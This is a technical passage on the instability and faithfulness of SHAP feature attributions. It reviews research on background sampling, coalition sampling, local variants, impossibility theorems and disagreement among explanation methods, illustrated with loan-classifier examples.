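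### Why rankings change, even for confident predictions

The German Credit applicant for whom two runs gave entirely different top-three lists is an extreme case. Only 0.2% of simulated sets of five rankings disagree as much as this applicant's five did. For the median applicant, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. The extreme case still shows clearly how the ranking breaks down:

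| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Amount of credit | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Duration of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

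The medians of the first four features lie within 0.017 of one another, while each attribution varies by at least 0.037. No feature reached the top three in four runs. In a case like this, it would be fairer to report that savings, checking account and credit history all counted against the applicant to a similar degree than to rank the features.

The classifier gave this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, so even a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions above 90% or below 10% with those between 40% and 60%. The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but for several models on Give Me Some Credit, the confident predictions did. A likely reason is that when few borrowers default, a confident prediction of low risk is close to the average prediction. There is then little difference to divide among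 the features, and small attributions tend to lie close together. Hwang and colleagues also suggest this reason, but their comparison doesn't test it.

Repeated runs can differ because they use different background rows or different coalitions. Kernel SHAP had a large enough budget to use every coalition on datasets with up to ten features, including Give Me Some Credit, so the disagreement there comes from the background. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, of which each run used at most 1,024. When every run used all 790 training rows as its background, the top three features still differed in roughly 9–13% of comparisons for the neural networks. Because the backgrounds were identical, the coalitions are the obvious cause. On Diabetes, which has few enough features (eight) for every coalition to be used, the disagreement vanished once the runs used the full background.

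Explanations were even less stable on a heart-patient dataset with many more features (278). Hwang and colleagues limited each explanation to ten features, and the leading feature differed between the two runs in 34–38% of comparisons. Conditional filling-in does not solve the problem, because it also needs an estimate. On Diabetes, the leading feature differed between runs in 5–6% of comparisons with conditional filling-in and 7–9% with marginal filling-in.

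### Larger and better-chosen backgrounds

The obvious remedy is a larger background dataset. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using a neural network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. They drew 100 backgrounds of each size and explained 13,476 admissions with each one. When the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, the variance of age's attribution fell from 153 to 11 in the study's units, and the variance of heart rate's attribution fell from 27 to 5. Theory predicts a tenfold fall, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of rows.

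Yuan and colleagues also summed the absolute attributions over all patients to rank the features for the whole model. They split each ranking into quarters and measured how well the quarters matched between runs, with 1 for a perfect match. At 100 rows, the scores were 0.90 for the top quarter, 0.79 and 0.83 for the middle two, and 0.95 for the bottom. They conclude that SHAP is more reliable for the most and least important features than for those in between. Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, because a feature can leave a middle quarter in two directions but the top or bottom quarter in only one. A stable top quarter for the whole model also doesn't imply that the top features are stable for one patient, because summing over thousands of patients averages out errors.

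In Hwang and colleagues' later experiments, raising the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of differing top threes on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, which is a serious obstacle to explaining a whole test set, since 9,000 predictions already took 24 hours with 100 rows. That is about ten seconds per prediction, so a bank explaining one rejection would need under three minutes with 1,600 rows. Using all 36,000 training rows would take about an hour and remove the variation from the background altogether.

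Another option is to choose the background rows better. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) use kernel thinning to pick a small set of rows that closely resembles the full data. They measure resemblance by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap between the two sets' averages of any function in a broad class of smooth functions. A small discrepancy helps because every value $v(S)$ in marginal SHAP is an average over background rows. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the error in $v(S)$ is at most a constant times an estimate of the discrepancy.

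One study repeated each calculation 33 times on five datasets and compared the results with explanations that used a much larger background. Compressed backgrounds, whose rows are chosen to represent the full data, reduced the average error of SHAP and of a related global method by 20–45% compared with random backgrounds of the same size. They also made the estimates about 50% more stable. Random sampling needed two to three times as many rows to do equally well. Choosing 128 rows from 20,000 took under a second.

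Many rankings remain unstable even when the average error is smaller. When Hwang and colleagues tested compressed backgrounds, the leading feature differed in 32.0% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, down from 42.9%, but the figures rose slightly on German Credit and Diabetes, to 4.9% and 7.3%. These results do not contradict those of Baniecki and colleagues, because even a halved error can change the order of two attributions that are almost equal.

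### Stable answers to a different question

In tests by Hwang and colleagues, backgrounds made by K-means clustering gave by far the steadiest explanations. The method sorts the population into, say, 100 clusters and uses the centre of each as a background row. Different runs find similar centres, so the attributions hardly change. But the average output for the centres can differ from the average output for the people, and runs that find the same clusters repeat this difference. Suppose a cluster contains two people with incomes of 20 and 60, and the classifier outputs 1 for incomes above 50 and 0 otherwise. Their average output is 1/2, but the output for the cluster's centre, at 40, is 0.

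Hwang and colleagues compared the sampled explanations with ones that used the full training set as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background top three in 89% of comparisons with K-means, 6% with random rows and 16% with compressed backgrounds. Across all five models, the K-means figure was between 78% and 90%. The neural network results are less certain because some of the sampled and full-background runs seem to have explained slightly different versions of the network. Choosing a method only by how well its runs agreed would have favoured K-means, the worst approximation of the three.

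Hwang and colleagues point out that the K-means attributions may be right for the compressed population, which is a different population. Those attributions are of little use to someone who wanted a comparison with real borrowers. Hentschel's default background also changes the comparison, but the change is explicit and serves a stated question.

Kelodjou and colleagues change how Kernel SHAP chooses coalitions. They group coalitions in layers, where the first layer contains those with only one feature present or only one absent, the second those with two present or two absent, and so on. Kernel SHAP gives the lowest layers the most weight and includes them in full, then fills the rest of its budget with random coalitions from all the remaining layers. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, it completes the first two layers, which contain 240, and draws the other 960 at random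 from more than 32,000. Kelodjou and colleagues instead complete the third layer, which contains 910, and draw only the last 50 at random, all from the fourth. If the budget ends exactly where a layer ends, their method draws no coalitions at random, so every run with the same background gives the same result.

They also propose stopping after the first layer. Each feature then gets the average of its marginal contributions when it arrives first and when it arrives last, and adding the same amount to every attribution makes them sum to the right total. This is very fast, since $d$ features need only $2d$ coalitions, but the result can differ from the Shapley values. For example, suppose a classifier approves applicants with a high income and either a good history or a guarantor, and ignores age. The applicant has a high income, a good history and a guarantor, while the baseline has none of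 these and a different age.

| | Income | History | Guarantor | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| First layer only | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Only income changes the output when it is added last, so the averages are 1/2 for income and 0 for the rest. The correction then spreads the missing 1/2 equally over all four features, including age. The shortcut meets the efficiency, symmetry and linearity conditions but not the null-player one, and on every run the applicant would see the same value for age as for credit history.

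On real data, the shortcut's accuracy varied widely. Kelodjou and colleagues compared it with exact SHAP values using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the shortcut does no better than giving every feature the same attribution. The average $R^2$ was 0.98 or 0.99 for each of three models of Boston house prices. For a random forest that predicted credit-card defaults, it was 0.02 across the ten customers they tested.

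A bank could get the same list on every run even more easily by fixing the software's random seed, the number that determines its random draws. This would hide the sampling error without reducing it. Baniecki and colleagues warn that people can also exploit unstable sampling by trying several seeds and keeping the result they like.

### Reporting the spread

Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the explanation and reporting how much it varies, as in the table for the German Credit applicant. Each feature gets a median, a range of attributions and ranks, and the number of runs in which it reached the top three. Five runs take five times as much computation as one, but averaging them also improves the estimate. If each run uses all coalitions, the average of five attributions with 100 background rows each equals the attribution computed with all 500 rows, because marginal attributions are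 averages over single rows.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure of how far down a ranking can be trusted. They explain each input 50 times and estimate from the results how each feature's attribution is distributed. Two features with distributions $p$ and $q$ have the separation

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

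which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The user sets a threshold, and an explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least that much. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, the separation depends only on the gap between their means relative to that deviation. In the linear example, attributions of 1 and 0.8 with typical errors of 0.2 have a separation of only 0.55. With 1,600 rows it rises to 0.98.

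Conti and colleagues tested SHAP, LIME and the counterfactual-based method DiCE on four datasets. SHAP usually had the most trustworthy rankings. On a heart disease dataset, for example, its $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for 74% of inputs, while LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's for 36%. On two of the datasets, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in all 50 runs. But the experiments used the same background dataset throughout, so the results don't include the variation that Hwang and colleagues found when they redrew it.

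The measure also treats each feature's distribution separately. If two attributions rise and fall together from run to run, their ranges can overlap even though one is always larger, and the measure will understate how reliable their order is. A high $k$ also does not show that the ranking is right. For example, a K-means background would probably score well simply because its attributions hardly vary.

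### Comparing one input with distant ones

Even a perfectly repeatable SHAP explanation may reveal little about how the classifier behaves near the applicant. The explanation is local in that it concerns one prediction, but the background rows can come from anywhere in the population. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose formula depends on the sign of its first feature:

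$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1>0\\ -x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1\le 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose the background values of the two features are independent and standard normal, and $x_2$ is fixed at 2. The output is then 8 when $x_1$ is positive and −4 otherwise. The SHAP attribution of $x_1$ is 3.75 when $x_1$ is positive and −3.75 otherwise. An input far from the boundary therefore gets the same explanation as one right next to it on the same side, although a small change could move only the second across the boundary.

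Neighbourhood SHAP is a version of SHAP that gives more weight to background rows near the input. A row at distance $D$ from the input gets the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where the user chooses the width $\sigma$. With this weighting, the attribution of $x_1$ shrinks as the input moves away from the boundary. A very large width gives ordinary SHAP. As the width shrinks towards zero, so do the attributions, because comparing an input only with near-copies of itself leaves almost no difference in prediction to explain.

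In one example, a model predicted how many bicycles people would rent on an unusually warm day. Temperature had a positive attribution when the day was compared with all days, and a negative one when it was compared with similar days. The correlation between temperature and rentals followed the same pattern, at 0.47 over all days and −0.08 among days about as warm as this one. People generally cycle more in warm weather, but great heat may keep some at home. Both attributions are correct, but an operator deciding how many bicycles to put out on hot days would want the one based on similar days.

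Changing the width alters only the weights, so it requires no further runs of the classifier. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the attributions over a range of widths. But a narrow neighbourhood increases sampling error. If only 20 of 1,000 background rows lie near the applicant, the explanation will vary about as much as one with a background of 20 rows. Distances also become less meaningful when there are many features. A more local explanation therefore needs more data near the applicant, but unusual applicants, for whom the ordinary comparison is least suitable, have the fewest neighbours.

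### Similar inputs with different explanations

In 2018, when SHAP was a year old, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. To test this they searched the neighbourhood of an input $x$ for the point $x'$ where the explanation changed most relative to the distance:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

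This measure estimates a local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change near a point. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, the estimate compares only real cases from the test set.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but that explanations for a small neural network on the same kind of data varied considerably between neighbouring points. They also explained random forests on several standard datasets and found, for example, two almost identical entries in the Boston housing data with very different attributions. In image tests, gradient methods were generally more stable than methods that alter the input, but they could also be unstable. When an image of a dog was changed in a way people could hardly see, one network's probability for "bull mastiff" only moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307,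 yet the saliency map looked completely different.

These results show that explanations can change abruptly, but not that the methods were at fault. Part of the change may be sampling error. If a method draws new samples for each input and its attributions vary by 0.01 between runs, then for two inputs 0.001 apart, the ratio of the change in attributions to the change in input can be 10 even if the correct explanations are identical. The output of a random forest also changes in jumps, so the explanations of two very similar inputs should sometimes differ.

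Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked out how much of the change the classifier itself can cause. Suppose its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. With marginal filling-in, the missing features get the same substitutes for both inputs, so $v(S)$ can change by at most $L\|x-x'\|$. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such values and can change by at most twice as much, and so can an average of marginal contributions. For $d$ features together this gives

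$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|$$

When missing features are filled in conditionally, changing the known features also changes the group of people who supply the substitute values. Lin and colleagues therefore replace $L$ with $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the maximum size of the output and $M$ is an upper limit on how fast that group's distribution can change. If one feature is nearly a copy of others, $M$ can be very large, and conditional attributions can then change sharply even when the classifier's output does not.

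The bound suggests that a smoother classifier should have more stable attributions. Lin and colleagues trained networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce $L$, and the Shapley attributions became more stable on wine data and images of handwritten digits. However, they call their bounds conservative, since $L$ has to cover the steepest part of the classifier. Decision trees and random forests have no finite $L$, so the bound does not apply to them.

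The same reasoning helps to decide when a sharp change is correct. If the values $v(S)$ are nearly the same for two inputs, the Shapley attributions must be too, so a large change in exact attributions means that the average output changed for at least one set of known features. In the model of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, moving $x_1$ from just below zero to just above it raises the output by 12 and the attribution of $x_1$ by 7.5, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about the model.

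An explanation can rightly change between similar inputs even when the prediction does not, because the output can depend on different features at each input. For example, a model that outputs the larger of two features returns 1.01 for both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01). The gradient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is correct because only the larger feature affects the output at each input. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley attributions change only from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), because they also account for what each feature would contribute without the other. Their order still reverses, so a user who saw only the ranking would think the explanation had changed completely.

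To investigate a sharp change, an analyst can first explain both inputs with the same background and the same coalitions, using all coalitions if possible, to rule out sampling differences between the two explanations. If the change remains, the analyst can trace its source in the values $v(S)$. It may come from a real threshold, such as a minimum income for a loan, or from composite inputs that no applicant would submit. In the second case, the change correctly describes the classifier's behaviour but is of little use to the applicant.

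According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whether an explanation should keep even the jumps that come from the classifier itself depends on what the explanation is for. They give the example of an image classifier that relies partly on the subject of a picture and partly on background noise that differs from one image to the next. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noise in the explanation. Someone who wants to understand both the subject and the model should focus on what the classifier uses consistently in similar images, and may reasonably want explanations that are steadier than the classifier.

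Ghalebikesabi and colleagues offer a method for the second purpose, Smoothed SHAP, which averages the attributions of similar inputs. Their example is a model that predicts fitness partly from body weight. Weight varies during the day and scales are inaccurate, so an explanation for a range of weights may be more useful than one for a single reading. Widening the range makes the explanation steadier, but it then reflects less of the model's behaviour at the actual input. In their model with two formulas, the attributions on either side of the boundary are equal and opposite, so the smoothed attribution of $x_1$ at the boundary is 0, even though a tiny change in $x_1$ alters the output most there. If a loan classifier had a similar cut-off for income, the smoothed explanation for a rejected applicant just below it could show income as hardly mattering, when a slightly higher income would have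 secured the loan.

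## Whether an attribution is faithful to the model

Even an exact attribution that never changes between runs can mislead people about the model. Suppose two classifiers each use a single feature that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often in the background data. With one feature, there are no coalitions to sample, and marginal and conditional filling-in give the same result, so the attribution is the output minus the average output.

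| Value of the feature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of $f$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Output of $g$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

When the feature is 2, its attribution is +0.2 for both classifiers, but raising it to 3 lowers the output of $f$ by 0.3 and raises the output of $g$ by 0.3. When the feature is 0, its attribution for $f$ is 0, although any other value would change the output of $f$.

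Whether an attribution is faithful therefore depends on the question it is used to answer. The +0.2 correctly measures how far this output is above the average, but it does not show whether the output would rise if the feature did. Similarly, the 0 does not show whether the model uses the feature.

### Measures that disagree

Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that three of the best known can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that pick out a few features as important. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's score remains when only those features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when they are deleted.

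These two can conflict in a loan classifier that scores applicants 0 if they have neither a high income nor a guarantor, 0.5 if they have at least one, and 1 if they also have a good repayment history. One applicant has all three advantages.

| Feature picked as the explanation | Score with only this feature | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 1 |
| History | 0 | 0.5 |

Income is the better explanation by sufficiency, because income alone preserves half the score. History is better by comprehensiveness, because nothing makes up for a bad history, whereas the guarantor can replace a missing income. If the baseline is an applicant with none of the advantages, each of the three features has a Shapley value of 1/3.

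The third measure, infidelity, treats attributions as slopes. One shifts the input by a random amount $I$, multiplies each attribution by the shift in its feature, and compares the total with the real change in output:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Even a correct Shapley value can do badly by this measure. In the linear model with a weight of 0.1 on income, an applicant with an income of 40, compared with a mean of 30, has an income attribution of +1. If that attribution is read as a slope, losing one unit of income should lower the model's output by 1 point, but it actually lowers it by 0.1.

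Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the phrase "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" leaves several choices open, such as what the explanation claims and which inputs bear on that claim. They also conclude that these choices have to be justified by the setting in which the explanation is used. In the United States, for instance, a lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons. That requirement supports some choices about how to select the reasons but does not settle all of them.

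### What an attribution cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Many people use attributions to predict how a small change in a feature would affect the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than a coin toss. They treat the problem as a test between two hypotheses about how the output depends on one feature near the applicant's value, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The user chooses between them after seeing only the attributions, and may choose at random.

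Specificity is the probability of choosing the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the attributions and picks the second hypothesis with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$. The theorem is that no use of the attributions can beat this:

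$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the background average, which is also called the efficiency condition. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but plain gradients are not complete.

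There are two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and the background includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour under study, inside the neighbourhood, with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not.

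The proof builds on the one-feature example. If a model depends on a single feature, completeness and linearity force the attribution to be the output minus the background average. That average depends partly on distant inputs, where the model's output can be anything. In the example, changing the output of $g$ at 0 from 0 to 0.8 lowers the attribution at 2 from +0.2 to 0, even though $g$ is unchanged between 1 and 3. With enough freedom to choose the distant outputs, one can give any local behaviour any attribution. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same attributions, and nobody who sees only the attributions can tell them apart.

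"No better than random guessing" thus refers to what attributions can guarantee, and does not mean that attributions for ordinary trained models are wrong half the time. A user with good reason to rule out the problematic models may do better. The construction also needs an unbounded output, such as a network's raw score. A probability cannot exceed 1, so changing $g$ at 0 alone could never push the attribution at 2 below −0.05. SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what people can conclude from the resulting attributions. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

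Inferring the sign of a model's slope from an attribution can often give the wrong answer, even for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the family $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For $n=2$, the input $x=1$, and a background with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the slope is $2a-1$ and the attribution is $0.4a-1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, as it is for about 30% of the models.

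### Trained networks and direct queries

To test whether real networks behave like the worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They explained 20 test inputs per network and asked whether the output tends to be higher when a given feature goes up than when it goes down, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the correct answers by running each network on 20 altered copies of the input, with the feature shifted by up to a tenth of its range.

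SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On some tabular datasets, LIME, plain gradients and gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input did much better. On images, every method was close to chance.

This evidence is weaker than it looks for the first question. The test took a high attribution to mean that raising the feature raises the output. This rule fails even for a linear model, where the attribution $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ has the same sign as the weight only for people above the mean. Anyone who knows the mean can still recover the weight exactly by dividing the attribution by $x_i-\mu_i$. The experiment is good evidence against using an attribution's sign as advice on whether to raise a feature, as people do, but it doesn't show that the attributions of trained networks contain no information about the direction of a feature's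 effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the relevant inputs instead. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in a feature, and a user wants to know whether it changes by $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$ above the applicant's value. If it does so at one point, it must differ at least slightly from the original output at every point closer than $\varepsilon/L$ to that point. A query at a random point in the range therefore detects the change with probability at least $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.2, and eleven queries detect the change at least 91% of the time. If no query shows any change, the user concludes that there is none, so a feature with no effect never causes a false alarm.

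The number of model evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity above 90%. A SHAP explanation with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows takes about 100,000. The sensitivity guarantee requires a known limit $L$, which tree ensembles lack. But checking whether a specific higher income would have been enough for a rejected applicant takes only one run of any classifier, including a tree ensemble.

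Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts the theorem but does not regard it as a reason to give up on explaining black boxes. Oh concludes that scientists should prefer methods built for a specific task to general-purpose ones such as SHAP.

### Relevant features without attributions

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a different criticism, based on logic. They look for sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that if those features keep the applicant's values, the classifier gives the same answer whatever the other features' values are. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. One might expect irrelevant features to have an attribution of 0 and relevant features to have a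 nonzero attribution.

One of their examples can be read as a loan classifier that judges self-employed applicants by their savings and everyone else by their income. The three features are binary, and all eight combinations are equally common in the background data. The classifier denies a loan to applicant A, who is self-employed with low savings and a high income, but approves one for applicant B, who differs only in having high savings.

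| Features treated as known | Average output for A | Average output for B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| employment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| savings | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| income | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| employment and savings | 0 | 1 |
| employment and income | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| savings and income | 1/2 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 1 |

For A, employment and savings together guarantee the denial, and no set without both of them does. Income is therefore irrelevant. But it raises the average by 1/4 when it becomes known first, and again by 1/4 when it becomes known after savings alone. With the Shapley weights for these two cases, its attribution is

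$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac18$$

Employment gets −1/4 and savings −3/8. For B, employment with savings guarantees approval, and so does savings with income. All three features are relevant, yet the attribution of employment is 0. Learning that B is self-employed raises the average from 3/4 to 1 if only savings are known and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if only income is known, and the two effects cancel.

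An irrelevant feature can have the largest attribution. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe a classifier with four features that outputs 1 only if the fourth is 1 and exactly one of the others is 0. If all four are 1, the output is 0, and the first three features guarantee that output whatever the fourth is. Yet the fourth gets an attribution of 0.17, and each of the others gets −0.12. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist for every number of features from four up.

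They also checked all 65,536 classifiers with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. In 99.7% of them, some irrelevant feature had a nonzero attribution for at least one input, and in 62% an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The rate of misranking per prediction was lower. There were about 105,000 such misrankings among more than a million combinations of classifier and input, so at most one prediction in ten was affected.

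These examples show that a feature can have a nonzero attribution without helping to settle the decision, or a zero attribution despite playing a part in it. The attributions may still be correct as averages. High income raises the average output for people about whom nothing else is known, because the classifier uses income for everyone who is not self-employed. But A is self-employed, so a letter listing high income as a point in A's favour would be misleading.

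### A value function based on guarantees

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the value function is at fault, not Shapley's formula. They replace the average output with a value function where $v(S)=1$ if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and $v(S)=0$ if they don't. They prove that irrelevant features then always get a score of 0 and relevant features get a positive score.

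The loan example shows the difference. For A, a set has value 1 only if it contains both employment and savings, so each of these gets 1/2 and income gets 0. For B, a set needs savings and at least one of the other two. Savings complete a guarantee whenever they don't come first, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so they get 2/3. Employment and income get 1/6 each.

This repair also changes what the attributions measure. The new attributions are never negative, so they cannot show that A's high income would normally have counted in A's favour. A set of features that preserves the decision for 99% of combinations of values gets the same value, 0, as one that preserves it for hardly any. The guarantee must also hold for combinations that no applicant would submit. Computing the new attributions is NP-hard for some types of classifier whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

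Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder version, in which $v(S)$ is the share of combinations that leave the predicted class unchanged. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the milder version never did. But if the output can only be 0 or 1, this share is either the average output or 1 minus the average output, so the attributions stay the same apart from their signs, and employment still gets 0 for applicant B.

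The failures also occur in models whose outputs are not yes-or-no. In another of their examples, a model outputs 1 whenever its first feature is 1. Otherwise it outputs 3/2 if the second feature is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. At the input (1,1), the first feature alone determines the output, but its attribution is 0, while the second feature's is 1/4. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar failures in models whose output changes continuously.

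They also compared SHAP's rankings with those from the guarantee-based value function on eleven datasets and reported "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. The average rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. Low overlap is expected when two value functions measure different things, and it cannot show which ranking is more useful.

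### Tests with known answers

Faithfulness is easiest to test when researchers can work out the correct answer independently of the explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva did this for decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets, computing both the Shapley values and the relevance of each feature exactly. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3% of inputs on one dataset and for 25–59% on the other five. They found no relevant feature with an attribution of 0. The benchmarks are artificial logic problems with at most ten features, and the percentages count every possible input equally, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens with real borrowers.

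Another approach is to control which features are informative in the training data. *Feature salience* (2026) trained some networks on images with a watermark associated with one class, some on images with the watermark balanced across classes, and some on images without a watermark. An explanation that reflects what is useful for the task should highlight the watermark only in the first case. The study tested five attribution methods, including a gradient-based version of SHAP, and concluded that how conspicuous a feature is matters more than how informative it is.

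However, we can't be sure what a network responds to from its training data alone. It may respond to a balanced watermark even though this doesn't help it classify images, and an explanation that highlighted the watermark would then be faithful to the network. The choice of baseline may also have affected the SHAP attributions. The baseline was an image of zeros, and this version of SHAP multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which favours bright pixels.

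Researchers can also intervene on the features and compare the effects with the attributions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 internal features of a language model. Features with larger SHAP attributions tended to have larger effects, but the rank correlation was only 0.26 when the attributions came from a linear classifier and 0.28 when they came from a small neural network. The attributions had no detectable correlation with the direction of the effects. The linear classifier's weights did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41, which fits the fact that in a linear model the weight alone gives the direction of a feature's effect.

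Results on ordinary tabular data are better. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports how well attributions match the effects of perturbing the features, for groups of models that predict about equally well. On California housing data, the rank correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On wine data, which has eleven correlated chemical measurements, it was 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME. Random attributions would score about 0, so these attributions contain information about how the models respond to changes, although the theorem rules out any general guarantee that they will. The scores also depend on how the test perturbs the features, because a different kind of perturbation could change the ranking that the attributions are compared against.

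### What a Shapley value does establish

With marginal filling-in, an exact Shapley value has the same precise meaning for every model. Suppose we replace the features of a random person from the background with the applicant's, one at a time and in random order. A feature's attribution is the average change in the output when that feature is replaced. For applicant A, replacing the background person's income with A's high income raises the output by 1/8 on average.

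A nonzero marginal attribution proves that the classifier uses the feature for at least some inputs, though these may be inputs that nobody would submit. If the output never depended on income, replacing income would never change the output, and income's attribution would be exactly 0. An attribution of 0 does not prove that the classifier ignores the feature, because positive and negative changes can cancel, as they did for B's employment. An auditor who finds an attribution of 0 for a forbidden feature still has to change that feature on many inputs and check whether the output changes.

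## Why explanation methods disagree, and what averaging them does

An auditor who doubts one attribution can run a second explanation method on the same prediction, but the two results often conflict. Suppose two methods explain why a classifier rejected a loan applicant:

| | Income | History | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Method B | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

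*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines six measures of agreement. Four look only at each method's top $k$ features, those with the largest absolute attributions. The other two compare the whole ranking, or the ranking of features that interest the user.

| Measure | Definition | Methods A and B, $k=3$ | Two random rankings of 7 features, $k=5$ |
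|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that is in both lists | 1 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same rank with the same sign | 1/3 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 5/6 | 0.5 |

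Spearman's coefficient is $1-6\sum_i d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. Here history and savings swap places, which gives $1-12/60=0.8$.

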